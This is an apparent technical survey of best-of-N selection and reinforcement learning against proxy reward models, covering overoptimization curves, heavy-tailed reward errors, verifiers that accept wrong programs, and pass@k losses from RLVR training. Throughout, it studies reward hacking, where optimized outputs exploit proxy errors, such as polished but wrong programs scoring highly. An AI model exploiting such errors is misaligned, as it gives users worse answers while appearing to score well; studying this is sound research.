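Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of the reference policy's responses at proxy quantile $u$. With a perfect proxy the curve rises from 0 to 1, and with a useless one it is flat. Best-of-N's response has quantile density $Nu^{N-1}$, so its expected true reward is

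$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As before, only the ranking of the scores matters. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this formula to work out the value of one more draw. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the best so far. For any level $u$, the current best lies below $u$ and the new draw above it with probability $u^N(1-u)$. Adding up the changes in $Q$ that the new draw jumps over gives

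$$V_{N+1}-V_N = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

If $Q$ never falls, no extra draw lowers the average. Quality can fall with N only if $Q$ turns down somewhere.

The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so when $N = 10$, the value of an eleventh draw depends mostly on the slope of $Q$ near the 91st percentile. For large $N$, best-of-N returns a response from the top $1/N$ about 63% of the time. If a fault affects only the top share $\delta$ of responses, it can change $V_N$ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$ times the range of true rewards. This limit is very small when $N$ is far below $1/\delta$.

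A severe fault can still matter well before that. In an earlier example, the true reward equals the proxy quantile, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless. Best-of-9 then averages 0.81 instead of the 0.90 it would average without the fault. Best-of-10 has the same average, and each further draw lowers it, because the growing risk of a worthless response outweighs the small improvement among the others.

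### How many times can quality turn?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, describes four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states that no other pattern is possible for best-of-N if the true reward is bounded.

That theorem is too strong. Suppose responses between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good, the top 0.001% are also good, and the rest are bad. Best-of-N then returns a good response 93% of the time at N = 6, less than 1% of the time at N = 600, and more than 99% of the time at N = 500,000. The proof mistakenly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove the weaker statement that $V_N$ has no more turning points than $Q$, so if $Q$ has one peak, quality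 has at most one peak.

In that case it is easy to find the best N from a sample of responses with known true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which treats N as continuous and solves for the point where the derivative of true reward is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

In the example with 1% worthless responses, the solution is 9.49, which rounds to 9. If $Q$ has several turning points, a solution may be only a local peak or a low point.

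HedgeTune can also set the temperature of soft best-of-N or the average number of draws in Best-of-Poisson. Best-of-Poisson makes one guaranteed draw plus a Poisson number of extra draws with mean $\mu$, so all the draws fall below quantile $u$ with probability $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$. Differentiating gives the density of the best draw's quantile, $(1+\mu u)e^{\mu(u-1)}$. For the same average quantile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds the tilted policy's by at most 0.007 nats. Because $\mu$ can be any positive number, it can be tuned more finely than the whole number of draws in best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson protects no better against a bad proxy, because it also favours the highest scores.

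In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 summaries for a single prompt and made the proxy wrong on the top 5%. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models as proxies on the preferences of a larger model, whose scores served as the true reward. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning found a setting near the peak. The unmodified reference policy did best when a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout.

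### What does a very high score reveal?

Suppose a response's proxy score is its true reward plus a random error. A very high score could come from a good response with a large error or from a bad response with a slightly larger one. How strongly the score indicates a good response depends on the relative probability of these two errors.

Suppose half the responses are good, with true reward 1, and half are bad, with true reward 0. A response that scores 10 has an error of 9 if it is good and 10 if it is bad. The table gives the probability that a response with a given score is good, for four error distributions. The Laplace distribution has density proportional to $e^{-|t|}$. The Student-t distribution has three degrees of freedom and is bell-shaped, but it produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian.

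| Proxy score | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Laplace | Student-t | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for good responses and 2 for bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.0000 |
| 100 | 1.0000 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.0000 |

Large Gaussian errors become rare at an accelerating rate, so the higher the winning score, the less likely it is to belong to a bad answer with a large error rather than a good answer with a smaller one. Quality keeps rising with N, but very slowly. The share of bad answers among those selected shrinks more slowly than any power of N.

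With Laplace error, each extra unit of error makes an error $e$ times less likely, however large it already is. Beyond a certain score, the odds that a response is good therefore stay at $e$ to 1, and quality levels off. In general, quality levels off at the average true reward of a policy tilted by the true reward, with $\beta$ equal to the scale of the error.

A Student-t error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence that the answer is good. As N grows, best-of-N first improves on the reference policy and then returns to its average. In this example the best N is 11, and the share of good answers falls to about 66% at 100 draws, 58% at 1,000 and 52% at 100,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues find that the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom and between 22 and 24 with five degrees, and that tripling the size of the errors hardly changes the best N.

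The results are worse still in the last column, where bad responses have more variable scores and so get almost all of the most extreme ones. Best-of-N returns a good answer 59% of the time at N = 3, about 40% at N = 16 and 0.3% at N = 1,000, compared with 50% for a random choice. This happens even though the errors are Gaussian and a good response outscores a bad one 67% of the time.

Gui, Shao and colleagues show that, for independent errors with density $p$ and a bounded true reward, the effect of drawing ever more samples depends on the limit of $-\frac{d}{dt}\log p(t)$ as $t$ grows. If the limit is infinite, the average true reward $Q$ approaches the best possible value. If it is positive and finite, $Q$ approaches a plateau, and if it is zero, $Q$ returns to the reference average. They also show that $Q$ never falls when $\log p$ is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors.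 When the errors are Gaussian but their variance depends on the true reward, $Q$ approaches the reward level with the largest variance, whether that level is high or low.

### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach similar conclusions in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for training with a KL penalty. With a heavy-tailed score, a policy can gain an enormous proxy reward while very rarely departing from the reference policy, as an earlier example showed. If the extreme scores come from error, true reward barely changes, because the policy nearly always returns an ordinary response.

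Independent errors with light tails are far less harmful. The tilt separates into two factors, $e^{(R+\varepsilon)/\beta} = e^{R/\beta}e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, where $R$ is the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is the error. If both factors have finite averages, the tilted policy has the same distribution of true reward as it would with a perfect proxy, and the error only adds to the policy's KL divergence.

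Kwa and colleagues also analyze a filter that accepts only samples scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and heavy-tailed, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference policy's. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

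Assuming that the proxy's error is independent of true reward is a strong assumption. Suppose true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except on mediocre responses, those with true reward between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, and its tails are light. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so the responses that pass a strict enough filter have an average true reward near zero.

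Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling-7B, scores unusually high. A policy that returned the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. These results suggest that heavy tails are unlikely to cause catastrophic failure in those models, but they don't rule out reward errors that depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why training against small reward models can still lower true quality.

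### Adapting to the scores on each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the distribution of proxy scores on each prompt to decide how strongly to select. Scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a "heavy tail" means that many scores are close to 1, which is different from heavy-tailed error. In the paper's model, a score is within $g$ of the maximum with probability $g^{1/\kappa}$. Evenly spread scores have $\kappa = 1$, and a larger $\kappa$ means more scores near the top.

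The Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails, estimates $\kappa$ from the top $K$ of the N scores, where $K$ is about $\sqrt N$. It averages the logarithms of the gap between 1 and the next score down, divided by each top score's own gap. For the four running draws and $K = 2$, the relevant gaps are 0.13, 0.48 and 0.69, and the estimate is

$$\hat\kappa = \tfrac12\left(\log\tfrac{0.69}{0.13}+\log\tfrac{0.69}{0.48}\right) \approx 1.02.$$

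Best-of-Tails converts this into $\alpha = 1+\hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa+\kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is a setting, and picks a candidate with score $r$ with probability proportional to

$$\left(1+(\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weights approach those of soft best-of-N. At $\alpha = 2$, they increase only linearly with the score. The argument is that steep weights are needed to find the few outstanding candidates when high scores are rare, but when high scores are common, there is little to gain and the main concern is exploiting the proxy's errors.

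Hsu and colleagues describe $\alpha = 2$ as InferenceTimePessimism, but their formula omits the threshold below which that method gives responses no probability. They write the pessimistic rule's weight as $r/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels when the weights are normalized. With evenly spread scores and many candidates, the rule is then the same as best-of-2.

In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 draws, best-of-N and soft best-of-N often lost accuracy at large N, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the pessimistic method without declining as the other two did. If the experiments used the rule as written, part of Best-of-Tails' advantage comes from comparison with a weak baseline. Hsu and colleagues warn that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws and can be inaccurate when scores form several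 clusters.

### How often does quality fall in practice?

Proxy scores alone can't show whether the top-scoring responses are good, so Gui, Shao and colleagues estimate $Q$ from responses with known true rewards. Their audit uses the tail excess, which is the average true reward of the top-scoring fraction of responses minus the average over all responses. If it is negative, the top-scoring responses are worse on average than a randomly chosen one.

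The first simulations used scores with known error distributions, six levels of correlation between proxy and true reward, and up to 512 draws. True reward was uniformly distributed in all 54 main settings. The error was independent of true reward in 48 of them and grew with the size of the true reward in the other six. As more samples were drawn, quality eventually fell in 24 settings, kept rising in 20, and plateaued or gave an inconclusive result in 10. The settings where it fell were exactly those with Student-t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced no downturn within 512 draws, although the theory predicts one eventually.

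A higher correlation delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the subsequent drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. In separate simulations, where bad responses had the most variable scores, quality fell even when the proxy ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

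A test with real reward models used 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH and 1,319 from GSM8K. Four reward models scored each answer with and without the question. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, dataset and scoring method showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy as N grew. When the Tulu-3 reward model scored MATH answers without the question, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256. The top 1% of answers by this model's score were 3.1 points less accurate than average without the question and 5.4 points more accurate with it.

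The missing question doesn't fully explain the downturn. Replacing the question with a placeholder while keeping the usual conversation format moved the peak to N = 96 and left no clear downturn. The original answer-only test had also put the answer in the user's turn, which the reward model probably wasn't trained to score.

The broadest test used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. It covered 13 reward models and five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, only six had a negative tail excess in the top eighth of scores, all on the programming task, MBPP+.

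| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ordered correctly | Tail excess, percentage points | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

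Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The four models with a best N of 1 ordered fewer than half the pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem. The wrong programs they ranked highest tended to look polished. These programs were longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid code with a documented main function.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus, the tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A limit on N chosen for one base model may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same task and reward model.

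Gui, Shao and colleagues then used half the prompts to choose a limit on N whenever the tail excess was negative, and tested the limit on the other half. On the six programming pairs, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, about the same gain as soft selection on ranks. Tail excess was only marginally better than the share of pairs ordered correctly at predicting where a limit would help, and the difference could be chance. The spread of the highest proxy scores was a poor predictor, which is some evidence against judging risk from scores alone, although the data didn't allow a direct test of Best-of-Tails.

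### What a finite pool can't certify

With a pool of 32 responses per prompt, we can measure how best-of-N behaves up to N = 32, but not whether quality will fall at larger N. Suppose the top millionth of responses by proxy score is worthless. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these responses change the average reward of best-of-N by at most 0.001 at N = 1,000, which is too little for most experiments to detect. At N = 1,000,000, best-of-N returns one of these responses 63% of the time.

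Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that for any pool size and margin of error, two curves $Q$ can give results within that margin of each other at every N up to the pool size, even though one of them later returns to the average. A rare heavy-tailed component in otherwise Gaussian error has the same effect. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool. The later decline doesn't matter to someone who never draws more responses than the pool contained, provided the prompts and the model stay the same.

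### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

When answers are either right or wrong, $Q(u)$ depends on how much more common a given score is among right answers than wrong ones. This ratio is the slope of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold changes. If the slope approaches 1 at the strictest thresholds, best-of-N returns to the base accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines this curve with the generator's coverage to determine exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best policy.

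With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, more draws can't lower the success rate if returning nothing also counts as a failure. On any one problem, more draws make it more likely that at least one answer passes, and they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right. The success rate on that problem therefore approaches that share as N grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the success rate is at most $Nf$ below that of a verifier that accepts the same right answers and no wrong ones, where $f$ is the share of wrong answers accepted, averaged over problems. If $f$ is 0.001, the gap at N = 16 is at most 1.6 percentage points.

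More attempts can do harm when a wrong answer is worse than none. In the earlier programming example, 10.9% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong on the easier problem and 84% on the harder one. Suppose the two problems are equally common, a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and returning nothing is worth 0. The average value peaks at 0.25 with six attempts, then falls towards 0.05 as the number of attempts grows. After six attempts, the easier problem usually has an accepted program already, so most newly accepted programs are for the harder problem, and most of those are wrong.

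Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that drawing more samples can make the output worse on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used its original tests as the verifier and a much larger test set, HumanEval+, to find wrong programs that passed. When they penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. For weak models and high penalties, it was zero.

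Weaker models also wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests. For many of them, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered answer from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap. Stroebl and colleagues traced much of this to a subset of problems with poor tests, where better tests would help more than more samples.

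## How do trained policies with the same reward differ?

Reinforcement learning can produce a model whose single answers have the same average reward as best-of-16. Models with the same average reward can still differ in how far they have moved from the base model, how varied their answers are, and how traits outside the reward have changed.

### Three policies with the same average score

Suppose the base model's scores are normal with standard deviation 1. Best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77. A filter that keeps the top 9.8% of responses gives the same gain, and so does a tilted policy with $\beta \approx 0.57$.

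| | Best-of-16 | Filter | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, in nats | 1.84 | 2.33 | 1.56 |
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 10.2 | no limit |
| Standard deviation of the returned score | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a response below the base average | 0.0015% | 0 | 3.9% |
| Draws per query | 16 | 10.2 on average | 1, if a model learns it exactly |

The tilted policy diverges least from the base model, but it returns a below-average response about once in 26 queries, compared with about once in 65,000 for best-of-16. Someone who wants to avoid the worst answers would therefore prefer best-of-16.

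A trained policy with this average score must have a divergence of at least 1.56 nats, but it could be much larger. When a policy $\pi$ has the same expected reward as the tilted policy $\pi_\beta$, the identity from the optimality proof reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\beta).$$

The last term is 0.28 nats for best-of-16 and 0.77 for the filter. For a trained model, it includes every change in wording or style that doesn't raise the reward. If such changes add only 0.02 nats per token, they add 10 nats over a 500-token answer.

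Selection can't make changes of this kind, because all three policies in the table keep the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores. An unrewarded trait therefore changes only if it is related to the score. For example, if average length rises linearly with the score and the correlation is 0.3, answers from each policy are 0.53 standard deviations longer on average. Training can change length by more or less than this, because it can also change which of several equally scored answers the model gives.

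### The two curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known comparison of selection and training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for so many measurements, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing.

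They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is not the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds close to the base model.

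Both formulas were chosen by trying different forms on the data, but the best-of-N formula was also tested on new data. It was chosen using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Average gold scores change smoothly with N, but the score for a single prompt can jump up and down. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge answer but which had a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, the answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

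Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the gold score, and also far more before the score began to fall. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-N searches close to the base model, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the trained policy's divergence from the base model grows roughly as the square of the number of steps.

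They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour greatly.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N. Much of its extra divergence apparently came from changes that affected neither score.

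Most of these runs had no KL penalty, but that probably doesn't make the comparison unfair to training. In separate runs, adding a penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also used only one set of prompts, and their proxy and gold models had the same architecture, so the two may share errors that human judges would notice.

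### Later comparisons of reward and divergence

WebGPT's best-of-64 answers beat the baseline more often than its reinforcement-learning answers did (68% against 58%), but the two methods weren't matched for reward or compute, since selection used 64 attempts per question. Nakano and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the difference. With more attempts, the model could visit many more websites and have the results judged afterwards. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers from the baseline and from best-of-N, which may have made it harder to exploit through selection than through training. Applying best-of-N to the trained model added little over best-of-N alone, perhaps because training had made its answers less varied.

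At equal divergence, best-of-N also tends to have a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, according to 2023 work cited by Aminian and colleagues.

The curve for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the curve fitted win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of the divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but it did not stop quality from falling and may have made the fall worse. Smaller models and models held closer to the base model relied more on simple features such as length. Gao and colleagues had also seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred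 short ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence is worth using when the proxy has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their model, true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all possible responses suits any given prompt. The gain of any policy with divergence $D$, trained or selected, is then at most

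$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the second term is 8.7 nats. A policy 100 nats away has the same upper limit as one 8.7 nats away, because the data don't contain enough information to support a larger gain.

They tested the predicted growth with $M$ using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for best-of-N and 99.1% for the tilted policy. They approximated the tilted policy by reweighting the sampled responses rather than training one. Since the two ideal methods behave similarly, the large divergence in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came more from the training process than from its objective.

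### Does training add abilities?

For tasks with checkable answers, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The usual test for new abilities is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

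This is also the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect checker.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

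A model given many attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result on these problems.

Two other explanations were also tested. When the trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its answers were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left accuracy on one attempt about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

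Another test measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical solutions, which suggests that training had not introduced an unfamiliar way of reasoning. But this test used only two problems.

High pass@k shows that a base model can produce correct answers when sampled repeatedly, but training may still add something of value. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an answer can be possible in principle but far too rare to find in practice. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts we allow the base model.

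### How training loses answers that selection keeps

The reinforcement learning objective doesn't explain the fall in pass@k. With a correct pass-or-fail reward, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of success on every problem by $e^{1/\beta}$, so its pass@k is higher than the base model's for every k. Best-of-N with a perfect checker also raises the success rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves.

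Suppose half of a set of problems are moderate, with a base success rate of 30%, and half are hard, with a base success rate of 1%. The last row of the table below is a hypothetical trained policy.

| Policy | Moderate problems | Hard problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 16% | 96% | 0 |
| Best-of-5, perfect checker | 83% | 4.9% | 44% | over 99.9% | 0.32 |
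| Tilted policy, odds multiplied by 10 | 81% | 9.2% | 45% | over 99.9% | 0.34 |
| Trained policy | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% | at least 0.40 |

The last three policies have almost the same accuracy and similar divergences, but the trained one has lost most of its ability to solve hard problems by repeated attempts. The base model overtakes it at k = 8. (The comparison flatters best-of-5, since 256 attempts with it take 1,280 draws from the base model.)

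A trained policy can get worse at some problems because one set of weights serves all of them. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models training as a tilt over solution strategies that different problems share. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies with equal probability. One always solves the same 70% of problems, and the other always solves only the remaining 30%. If training raises the use of the first strategy from 50% to 88%, accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. With three attempts per problem, however, the base model solves 87.5% of problems and the trained one solves 79%.

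Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in accuracy must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, only below-average strategies solve the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained model at large k. The base model may never overtake it if a generally useful strategy also works on those problems.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can solve. Liu partly assumes this conclusion, because the analysis uses a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates, and training can only change how often the policy uses each one. The analysis therefore can't show whether real training discovers or improves strategies.

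Limited sampling during training is another possible cause. Yue and colleagues drew eight responses per problem at each step of their controlled runs. On a problem with a 1% success rate, all eight fail 92% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to such problems, where the model can converge on a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one.

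Trained policies with the same accuracy can also differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been given a correct answer. Ideal reinforcement learning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally correct answers, as the tilted policy does. Self-distillation can shift that ratio further towards the more common answer, because the copy favours answers like the one it was given, and it is more likely to be given a common one.

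In one experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. Self-distillation matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on one attempt, but it gained much less from extra attempts than reinforcement learning did and explored fewer kinds of route. When connections were removed so that some routes no longer worked, the self-distilled model failed completely.

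### Replies and newer results

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a model can learn to solve new problems even when its pass@256 falls. It tracked individual problems during training and found that some became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the overall score did not show the gains.

Some of this movement could be chance. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.2% is solved within 256 attempts only 40% of the time, so it can seem to enter or leave the solvable set. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When training updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. The more often the model already solved the problems used for updates, the more pass@256 could decline.

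Help from a stronger model can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, and raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Since the teacher supplied new information, these gains don't show that reinforcement learning alone would have raised both.

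Measurements inside the model can show whether training changes its representations, which pass@k does not measure. In arithmetic, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the distribution of outputs without reshaping the model's representations of reasoning errors. This supports the view that training mainly concentrates probability, but only for the kind of representation the paper measured.

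These results suggest that standard training mostly makes a model better at problems it could already sometimes solve, and often makes it lose some rare solutions. Choosing different training problems can reverse this loss. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger training runs.

### Sharpening without outside feedback

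Concentrating probability can improve answers even when no new information enters the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. In their main case, the reward is the model's own log probability of a response, so the tilted policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Sharpening helps only when the model's most likely responses tend to be right. If a model gives the correct response 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, sharpening with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the correct response's probability to 73%. But if one of the same four responses is wrong and has probability 40%, while the correct one has 20%, sharpening lowers the correct one to 9%.

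Huang and colleagues tested sharpening by drawing 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest probability under the model. Across six tasks and seven models, this often beat greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Sharpening alone can therefore raise accuracy, but these experiments don't show that it accounts for all the gains from training with an outside checker.

In their theory, training also has an advantage over selection. Any method that only samples responses from the base model and reads off their probabilities needs more draws as the average of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid x)$ grows, where $y^*$ is the most likely response. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes avoid this, because learning from one response also changes the probabilities of others.

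Suppose a solution needs 20 independent steps, and the base model gets each right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the reward counts correct steps, training might raise the success rate per step to 90%, which would make 12% of complete solutions correct. The density ratio of a correct solution would be about 127,000, so best-of-N would need at least that many draws to match that ratio. If the reward counted only complete solutions, training would almost never produce a success to learn from.

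*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) found it crucial in programming to give partial credit for the fraction of tests passed, rather than reward only programs that passed them all. Training with partial credit raised pass@1, but pass@128 fell slightly and the answers became less varied.

### When can one draw match best-of-K?

A bound from October 2026 relates the reward of a single trained answer to that of selection. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, train a model $\pi_\theta$ on groups of $m$ responses from another policy, such as an older version of the same model. For each response, they subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

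$$R_i = r_i - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

Under the tilted policy, this adjusted reward is the same for every response to a prompt. Training therefore minimizes a measure of how much it varies within a group:

$$\beta\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{R_i/\beta}\right) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R_i.$$

The loss is zero only when all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal. For example, if two responses earn rewards of 1 and 0, $\beta = 0.5$, and the model still matches the reference, the loss is 0.22.

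Under the theorem, the expected reward of one response from the trained model is at least that of best-of-K from the policy that supplied the data, minus error terms for the remaining loss, the KL penalty, the finite data, and any mismatch between the reference policy and that policy. Groups of about K responses are enough for the comparison.

The bound also requires good coverage, which means the trained model must not make responses too much more likely than the policy that supplied them did. The worst-case ratio between the two probabilities can be huge for long answers. The bound applies to the loss over all groups, but in practice the algorithm trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Training can replace selection when the bound's conditions hold, but a particular run may not meet them.

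### When does training pay for itself?

If training does match best-of-N, it costs more at the start and less on each query. Let $T$ be the cost of training, measured in generated responses, and suppose that scoring is free. Training becomes cheaper after

$$\frac{T}{N-1}$$

queries, because each query then takes one draw instead of N.

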